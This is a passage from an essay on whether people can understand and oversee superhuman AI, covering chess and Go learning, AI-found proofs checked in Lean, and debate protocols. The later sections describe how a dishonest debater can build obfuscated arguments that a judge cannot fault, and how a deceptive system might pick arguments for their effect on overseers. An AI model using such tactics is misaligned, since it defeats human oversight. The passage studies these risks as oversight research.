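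| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. If improvement and decline had been equally likely for each of the ten concepts that changed, eight or more would have improved about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues, who describe the study as a proof of concept, report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. But the changes they report imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than their figure suggests.

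The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. The researchers had compared their student programs with others that learned from random positions, but they did not do the same with people. A grandmaster who had studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated puzzles might have improved just as much, by learning to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious. That only partly answers the objection, because the researchers built the puzzles from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so a general hint to look for something strange could have been very useful.

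There was also no later test to show whether the grandmasters remembered what they had learned or won more games with it.

### Why move the queen to c1?

In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are lined up to attack the black king on f8. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and try to break through. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row (Qc1) so that the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This plan takes pressure off the black king and is slow enough to give Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

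Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this move as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say that it is hard to label without oversimplifying. Few players would find Qc1 from this description. The grandmasters saw no labels and had to work out each concept from the puzzles.

People can sometimes give a good reason for a single move even when they can't name the concept behind it. In another puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour matters because White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is losing otherwise.

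That is a clear justification that a strong player can check. But in a second puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They speculate that people can learn the concept anyway, because the grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

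### What examples leave out

These results are some evidence that part of AlphaZero's competence is articulable, at least through worked examples. But learners still have to work out which details of an example matter. A player who has only seen the queen sacrifice succeed might try it while the pawn is still on h7, not knowing that it depends on the pawn being on h6.

A reason is also easier to pass on and criticise than tacit knowledge. If grandmasters learn to choose moves like Qc1 but can't say what the moves have in common, they have learned AlphaZero's skill as tacit knowledge, and could teach it only by showing others the same puzzles.

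Learning to make the same choices as an AI system would be enough for someone who wants to play better chess, but it could mislead an overseer, who would tend to approve of the system's mistakes too. An overseer who had learned Go entirely by imitating KataGo might, like KataGo, have failed to defend the ring of stones.

Reasons can also be hard to use. In the experiments by Muggleton's group, a correct but complicated rule made people play worse than they would have after practising without it. The best teaching may combine a short, incomplete reason with examples that show where it applies.

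### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go offers much more evidence than the chess study, because researchers can compare millions of moves from before and after superhuman programs appeared. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. According to Scientific American, the quality of human decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to improve after 2016–2017. Players also began introducing new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo's victories, new moves had on average contributed less to good play than familiar ones.

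Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found the largest improvements early in the game, where players are most uncertain. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year of the release of a free program, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

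Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while other players did. The chess study had no such comparison. Military service might have held the players back in other ways, but this is still good evidence that the programs caused much of the improvement.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used 1.3 million moves from three periods to examine whether Go players learned from programs' moves alone or needed something closer to an explanation. In the first period, which ended in March 2016, there was no superhuman program to learn from. In the second, players could study AlphaGo's moves but not its evaluations. In the third, which began in October 2017, they had open-source programs that showed their evaluations of possible moves. Learning appeared only in the third period, and the researchers conclude that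 explainability matters for learning from AI.

Their result could also come from players being able to test as many positions as they like. Anyone with an open-source program can enter their own positions and see its response to each alternative, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that came up. The study can't separate the benefit of this unlimited testing from the benefit of seeing evaluations. The evaluations show which move the program rates highest and how it predicts play will continue, but they aren't reasons in the ordinary sense, and the player still has to work out why that move is better.

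### Did the players understand or copy?

Some of the improvement is probably imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, and suggests that players are copying the program's solutions. Opening positions recur from game to game, so players can memorise moves for them, which may be one reason the early moves improved most. The rise in new moves doesn't rule out copying, because a move taken from a program is new the first time a person plays it.

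The middle of the game is a better test, because players soon reach positions that nobody has seen before. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fights on a board depend on one another. They had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, placed an extra stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times and combined the links into a single number they call *strategic tension*, which is high when a move in one place can upset several others.

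Professional Go players since 2016 have sustained higher tension than earlier professionals, close to the level of Leela Zero, a superhuman program. They do not seem to have achieved this by copying programs' simple habits. A mixed group of tournament programs tended to play far from the previous move and avoid contact with enemy stones, while modern professionals have shifted slightly toward playing closer and making more contact.

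AI may not be the only cause of the rise in tension, which began after 2008, when Go programs were improving but could not yet beat top professionals. Cerioli and colleagues also found that people still make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. People appear to have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they still find them hard to handle.

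The remaining gap is enormous. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human players below 3,900 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning, and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(5185 - 3900)/400}} \approx 0.0006$$

or about one win in 1,600 games. Part of this gap may come from calculation that no human could do in the time available, rather than from concepts that people have yet to learn.

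*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that superhuman game models can now justify their moves in English, so future players may get explanations as well as evaluations. These explanations may not describe how the model actually chose its move. Claude, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. But a student can learn from a sound reason for a move even if the model found the move differently.

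### Telling a person's sex from the retina

In chess and Go, people can test a reason by playing out the moves, but this doesn't work when the skill is seeing something people miss. For example, networks can tell from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, whether the patient is a man or a woman. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than chance.

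In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, with a score of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it would tell which was which 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then described another such network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives its score as 0.93. It classified 86.5% of photographs correctly, but only 78.6% when they came from a different source, so some of what it had learned may have been specific to the original collection.

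Researchers have tried to find out which parts of the eye such networks use. In Korot's network, the important area was around the fovea, the part of the retina responsible for sharp central vision. Another group's network relied on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A doctor who knows which area matters still doesn't know what to look for there. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the features behind these predictions remain hard to identify, even with maps of the network's attention and quantitative analysis.

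Other researchers began with features that people could already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an equation that combined features such as colour, optic disc shape and the paths of blood vessels to judge sex. In young adults it scored 0.78. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea.

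An eye doctor could learn more from this list than from a heat map, but the list leaves out much of the network's skill. Even a doctor who could judge every feature by eye as accurately as the measurements would rank only about 78% of pairs correctly, compared with the 97% reported for the best network. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of people. The rest of the network's advantage might come from one obvious feature that nobody has noticed, which people could learn quickly once someone pointed it out. It might also come from hundreds of faint differences that no one could add up by eye.

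The list may not describe the features the networks use either. It shows differences between men's and women's retinas that could justify a prediction, but a network might reach the same prediction from other features. That hardly matters to a doctor who wants to learn the skill, but it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to know whether the network will still work on photographs from another hospital.

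### New words for machine concepts

If a machine's concept has no name, people could invent one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compare this with the word "doomscrolling", which people coined when they needed it. Their method works on language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give the model examples of the concept the word should stand for, such as flattering answers. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the word must get its meaning from abilities the model already has.

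The researchers can then use the word in a prompt to control the model's behaviour. This worked for flattery, incorrect answers and text length, as well as for more complex concepts from an existing set of tests. They also taught models several concepts together, each with its own word.

The researchers then asked the models what the new words meant. One model defined a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. This method, which they call *plug-in evaluation*, tests fidelity by prediction without trusting the model's account of itself.

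A definition can pass this test and still be useless to people. Hewitt and colleagues found what they call *machine-only synonyms*, words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. An overseer could use such a word to control the model's behaviour reliably without understanding why the word worked or being able to guess what else it might do.

The concepts they name in their results were also ones people already had, so they could choose suitable examples. Nobody could easily write examples of the concept behind Qc1, but Schut and colleagues' method could in principle supply them, since it finds positions that share a concept before anyone knows what the concept is. A language model that played superhuman chess could then learn a word for the concept, and a player could ask whether the word applied to a new position, much as Kim and colleagues imagine in their proposal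 for agentic interpretability. The player would still have to learn what the word meant, probably by studying the same kind of puzzles the grandmasters studied.

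## What do proofs found by AI show about superhuman reasoning?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to work out the reasons for themselves. A mathematician who gets a result from an AI system is usually better off, because the result comes with a proof. A proof is a complete justification because it starts from accepted assumptions and reaches its conclusion by steps that anyone with enough training and patience can check. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so in some cases a machine has now outdone every expert and also proved that it was right.

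A proof can still leave out much of what mathematicians want. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a *logical* notion of proof from an *intelligible* one. A mechanical procedure can check a logical proof, with no need for anyone to understand it. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use on other problems. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first having some of the ideas that made it work. AI systems can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. Neither kind of proof has to describe how it was found, including the guesses and failed attempts along the way.

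### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program, the *kernel*, can check every step. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Translating a proof into such a language used to be very slow. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can pack, took about 20 years of human work to translate. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

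Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask about such code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog:

1. Does the formal statement match what the mathematicians meant?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not an altered version of it?
4. Does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

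Software can answer most of this, but the first question usually needs a person. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a natural-looking Lean version that doesn't exclude zero, which makes it false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would reject any proof of this false version, but a different mistake could make a hard theorem easy to prove. Some statements also take thousands of lines to write. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed it did.

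### A counterexample that anyone can check

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches space near each point. If this is never zero, someone who already knows roughly what the input was can recover it exactly from the output. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that they could then recover it without any such hint. In July Anthropic's model Fable helped to find a map for which this fails. With $u = 1 + xy$, it is

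$$F(x,y,z) = \big(u^3z + y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output:

$$F(0,0,-\tfrac14) = F(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = F(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2}) = (-\tfrac14,0,0)$$

Anyone can confirm this by substitution. For the second input, $u$ is −1/2, so the first number in the output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The announcement came on a Sunday afternoon, and *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had passed verification by the time Buzzard woke up the next morning.

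The formula doesn't show why it works. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of a map this complicated could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust between them, and Tao calls the cancellation an apparent "massive miracle".

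Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it two days after the announcement to need as few miracles as possible. His version starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example,

$$(t-1)(t^2-5t+6) = (t-2)(t^2-4t+3) = (t-3)(t^2-3t+2) = t^3-6t^2+11t-6$$

Someone who sees only the cubic on the right can't tell which of the three pairs produced it, but they can if they also know that the linear factor was close to $t-1$. People can therefore undo multiplication only with a hint, as the counterexample requires.

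The rest of the construction gets the number of variables right. A linear polynomial $at+b$ and a quadratic $ct^2+dt+e$ have five coefficients, and their product has four. Tao imposes two conditions:

$$a^2e - abd + cb^2 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad ad + bc = 1$$

The first condition rules out doubling one factor and halving the other to get the same product, and ensures that the factors have no root in common. The second fixes one coefficient of the cubic. The inputs and outputs now have three dimensions each, but the inputs form a curved shape inside a five-dimensional space, and the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. So there must be polynomials that convert points on the shape to points in ordinary space and back. Where $a$ is not zero, the conditions determine $d$ and $e$ from the other three coefficients. Where $a$ is zero, they reduce to $cb^2=1$ and $bc=1$, and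 the only solution is $b=c=1$, which is what Tao needs to join the two parts smoothly. He proves by calculation that this works, but admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Mathematicians had checked the result within a day and mostly understood it within three, though one step was still slightly mysterious. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to explain the published formula directly, and could account for which combinations of variables appear in it but not for the coefficients. Tao got further by describing the map in different terms, much as people could understand Shapiro's chess ending only after they had chosen suitable concepts.

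None of this shows how Fable and the people working with it found the map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes one mathematician's warning that finding it took more than a one-line prompt, and reports that many others are waiting for a full account. Tao's explanation is an excellent justification whether or not Fable used the idea.

### Familiar tools in an unexpected place

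In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper bound. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) explains that the model built its arrangements of points with class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for entirely different purposes.

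Checking the proof required specialists. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had written the proof, he would have recommended it to the field's most prestigious journal without hesitation. The nine also wrote that experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it.

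Number theorists already knew about class field towers, so the difficulty here was in the combination. This is evidence that superhuman results don't have to rest on concepts people lack. But language models learn mathematics from human writing, so they were likely to use human concepts. A system that learned mathematics without human writing, as AlphaZero learned chess without human games, might produce proofs that are harder to follow.

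### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI released a Lean proof and a paper for people to read, and a reader might assume that the Lean proof shows the paper is correct.

A written proof can be wrong even when its Lean translation compiles. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the code compiled.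 Someone who knew only that it had compiled might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is proved by a different calculation. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and the theorem is certain because Lean has checked a proof of it. But the paper is an explanation of that proof, and the proof's validity doesn't guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

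Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related results with a lot of help from AI, and Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mastodon that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The strategy is to keep adding small, rapid ripples to a flow and let its slower movements amplify them until they take over. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form.

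Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already model fluids well without knowing the answer, so most of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's result an answer but not yet a solution.

### Seventeen million lines

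The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it had no accompanying paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

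A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Experts had vetted the formal statement before the proof existed, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. People therefore had good reason to be sure of the result, though hardly anyone could say why it was true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results that appeared that day. The most digested had a readable paper, and the next had a readable but unpolished one. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas behind the Riemann proof to take years.

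The first progress came much sooner. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, but it proved none of them outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a new version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original. Most of the original lines evidently had nothing to do with the difficulty of the theorem.

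Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for reading. At about 300,000 lines, it is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof was again not the easiest to follow.

A very short proof can depend on a large body of earlier mathematics. In December Anthropic published a five-page proof, found by a Claude model, that settles the *invariant subspace problem*. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space keeps some line in place. The problem asks whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions, and Claude's counterexample shows that it needn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the Lean version of the proof back to its foundations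 and counted 55,855 definitions and results it relies on. Specialists can read the five pages because they already know much of this material, but a beginner might need years of study first.

### Human proofs that few could follow

Long before AI could write proofs, mathematicians accepted proofs that hardly anyone had followed. Before Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, he relied on a colleague, Nick Katz, to go through it. Further checking exposed a gap that took about a year to repair. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Historias de la IA* (2026) asks whether Lean, a proof assistant, could now do Katz's job. Lean could check the proof, but it couldn't ask Wiles what he meant, as Katz could.

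People have also had the opposite problem, with ideas they hadn't fully proved. De Toffoli and Duede recall that William Thurston had a major insight into the geometry of three-dimensional spaces but published incomplete proofs. Two critics complained in 1993 that work like this could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston hadn't fully put his understanding into words, whereas readers of the Riemann proof have every step in writing but have yet to extract the understanding from it.

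A proof in ordinary prose may be easier to learn from than Lean code, but it can be much harder to judge. Torres describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, released on the day of Alpöge's announcement, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

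### Will people lose the ability to judge?

Park fears that they will. He writes, "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." He argues that only people who have trained for years have this capacity, and that the United States is depleting it just as machines start to need supervision. In 2026, for example, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics.

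Two attempts to formalize the unit distance disproof in Lean support his point that checking still needs experts, because only someone who knew the mathematics would have seen how much was missing. One automated system filled gaps in the library with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Another team finished only by assuming the two deepest theorems the argument uses.

But the other cases of 2026 suggest that judging whether a result is true depends less on specialists than it used to. Dozens of people could compile the Riemann proof without understanding it. AI has also made results easier to understand. Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with three models. Both were already experts, so Park's worry seems stronger for the next generation than for this one. Students who never have to struggle with a proof may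 not learn to notice when a chatbot explains one incorrectly.

Some of the present confusion also comes from too little effort to explain the proofs. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new, and accuses OpenAI of neglecting this duty when it spread 372 results over 719 documents. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a complaint that most of these papers were hard to read even for experts, and also reports that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one and got it. Part of what the papers left out was what Collins calls relational knowledge, which OpenAI could have supplied.

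### Decisions that nobody can prove

Park proposes requiring AI systems to express the claims behind important decisions in a form that a machine can check. This would work where people can state precisely what they want, such as that a program never reveals a password. Computer scientists have also designed proofs in which a weak checker questions a much stronger prover, but these need a precise claim too.

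Most expert decisions don't come with a proof. A diagnostic system could prove that a feverish child has a 6% chance of serious infection, given a table of how often each sign accompanies infection in children like her. That figure would be no more reliable than the table, and a doctor would still have to decide whether the table fits this child and whether 6% is enough to send her to hospital. Park accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

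Mathematicians with a proof can also ignore how the AI reached its result, because a valid proof is just as good if the model that produced it is deceptive. An overseer with only a plausible argument for sending the child home has to consider how the AI reached its conclusion, because a deceptive system could have chosen the argument for its effect on the overseer.

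## Must explanations become less faithful as the capability gap grows?

Yampolskiy's comparison of an AI system's user to a five-year-old asking where babies come from suggests that explanations must get worse as the listener falls further behind. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An overseer can take in only a fixed amount of information about each decision.
2. The larger the capability gap, the more information a faithful explanation of the delegate's decisions must contain.
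3. Once the gap is large enough, any explanation that the overseer can take in must therefore leave something out.
4. The more an explanation leaves out, the less faithful it is.

The theorems about complete descriptions can't settle this, because they take no account of who is reading.

An explanation can leave things out and still be faithful, as with the doctor who mentions only the mother's voice. The argument therefore directly shows only that explanations must become less complete. They will also become less faithful if the missing details often affect what the system does in other cases, which could easily happen with a system that weighs thousands of small factors.

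An overseer with little time can also rerun a case with one detail changed, such as the child's age. This is no harder when the capability gap is large, but it reveals only the effects she thinks to test for.

### Does a better player need a longer explanation?

In one counting game, two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1, then answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that makes the two moves sum to 5. This brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A poor player's strategy takes longer to describe, because the description has to include the mistakes.

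In this game, the most competent players are also the easiest to explain. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play it. Above a minimum level of general ability, better models wrote better programs, until they found the perfect strategy.

Chess may have no short strategy, but some superhuman results are brief, such as the formula that refuted the Jacobian conjecture. Often the explanation doesn't get longer, but the listener needs more concepts to follow it. Those concepts can take years to learn, as with the five-page proof about invariant subspaces. But an overseer who learns a concept once can use it to understand many later decisions.

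### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah suspects that models become easier to interpret as they improve, up to a point. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reported this conjecture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The simplest models, such as an equation with a few weights, are easy to understand. Small neural networks are much messier, and Olah thinks this is because they don't have room for the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. Stronger networks have clearer concepts. For example, he found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this trend to continue until models reach roughly human level, after which he thinks their concepts will stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

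If he is right, competence and clarity increase together until a system overtakes people, and the limited-overseer argument applies only from then on.

The original evidence for Olah's curve was thin. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, objected that classifiers only appeared to use nearly human concepts, since researchers didn't know how the networks constructed them. He also pointed out that when researchers search widely for the image that activates a neuron most strongly, the result is often unrecognizable. AlphaZero fits the curve in one respect, since its agreement with Stockfish's assessment of threats rose and then fell as it grew stronger.

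Olah left open whether people could understand alien concepts. When a commenter on Hubinger's post asked where AlphaGo would fall on the curve, Olah could only speculate, but he hoped that people could understand its concepts with effort and expected later concepts to "take more and more effort to understand". The four grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's puzzles gives this some support. Hubinger went further and suggested that the decline after human level might disappear if the overseer had help from AI.

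Help from an AI assistant would loosen the limit on how much an overseer can take in. Overseers can already spend months on a few important decisions or divide the work among a team. An assistant could also read a million lines and pick out the ten that matter. The overseer would then have to trust the assistant's choice, unless she could check the answer without trusting anyone.

### Checking without understanding

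Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a weak checker can sometimes verify a powerful stranger's answer without understanding it. A graph, in mathematics, is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Suppose a *prover* claims that two large graphs are really different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. The checker has no time to try every relabelling, so she does this instead:

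1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the labels on its dots and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph she started with.

If the graphs really differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. After $k$ rounds, the chance that a false claim survives is at most

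$$\frac{1}{2^k}$$

which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The checker ends up almost certain that the graphs differ but never learns why. The guarantee also holds however much more capable the prover is, so a growing gap doesn't weaken it.

Such *interactive proofs* exist for many problems, including some that would take the checker longer than the age of the universe to solve alone. But the problems have to be mathematically precise. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems fail if the computation includes a step that nobody can look inside, such as asking a person whether a clause in a contract is fair. They show that an overseer can still check some answers that depend on such steps if two provers compete.

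### How debate is supposed to work

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent would find the flaw and show it to the judge.

Suppose one AI system writes a long program and a second reviews it. The reviewer reports that one function gives the wrong result. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the result is correct, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on an outside library. The remaining disagreement is about which version of the library is installed. A person can check that in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

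Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge needs to read. Their method breaks a calculation into $s$ tiny steps, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into a third. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob has named, Alice's result for it and the two values that went into it. This comes to at most

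$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a billion steps that is about 33 bits, or roughly five characters of text, and a calculation a thousand times longer adds only 10 bits. So a judge whose intake barely grows can keep up with calculations that grow enormously.

This result is a strong reply to the limited-overseer argument, but only if the overseer wants to know whether an answer is correct. The judge learns almost nothing about why Alice's answer is right or how she found it. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob can always find a mistake if there is one.

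### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates they had run between people, many of them about physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

A dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. Repeating this many times produces a long argument in which some claims are false, but even the debater doesn't know which. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

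Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims it is prime because it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can also say the proof behind the quick test contains a mistake that is hard to find. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge could probably see through this example, but in their physics debates they found no way to distinguish the dishonest arguments from honest ones.

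They also point out that tacit knowledge, in the form of concepts learned from experience, often justifies experts in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. In a debate, an honest expert has to replace that experience with a long argument in simpler terms, and may not be able to spot the flaws in it. Even when the debate works well, the argument justifies the answer to the judge but may have little to do with how the expert reached it.

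### Two repairs and what they assume

In *doubly-efficient* debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, an honest debater can win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem. The judge answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is, and the method works even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. This works because debaters must write out their whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. In the software example, the author would have to document every line thoroughly enough to answer any reasonable objection in advance.

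That is a strong assumption for superhuman systems. If part of a system's competence is tacit, it may have no such argument to write out. Models can also already do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, avoid writing everything out by giving the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover splits the main claim into a few smaller ones.
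2. The estimator says how likely each of these is to be true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

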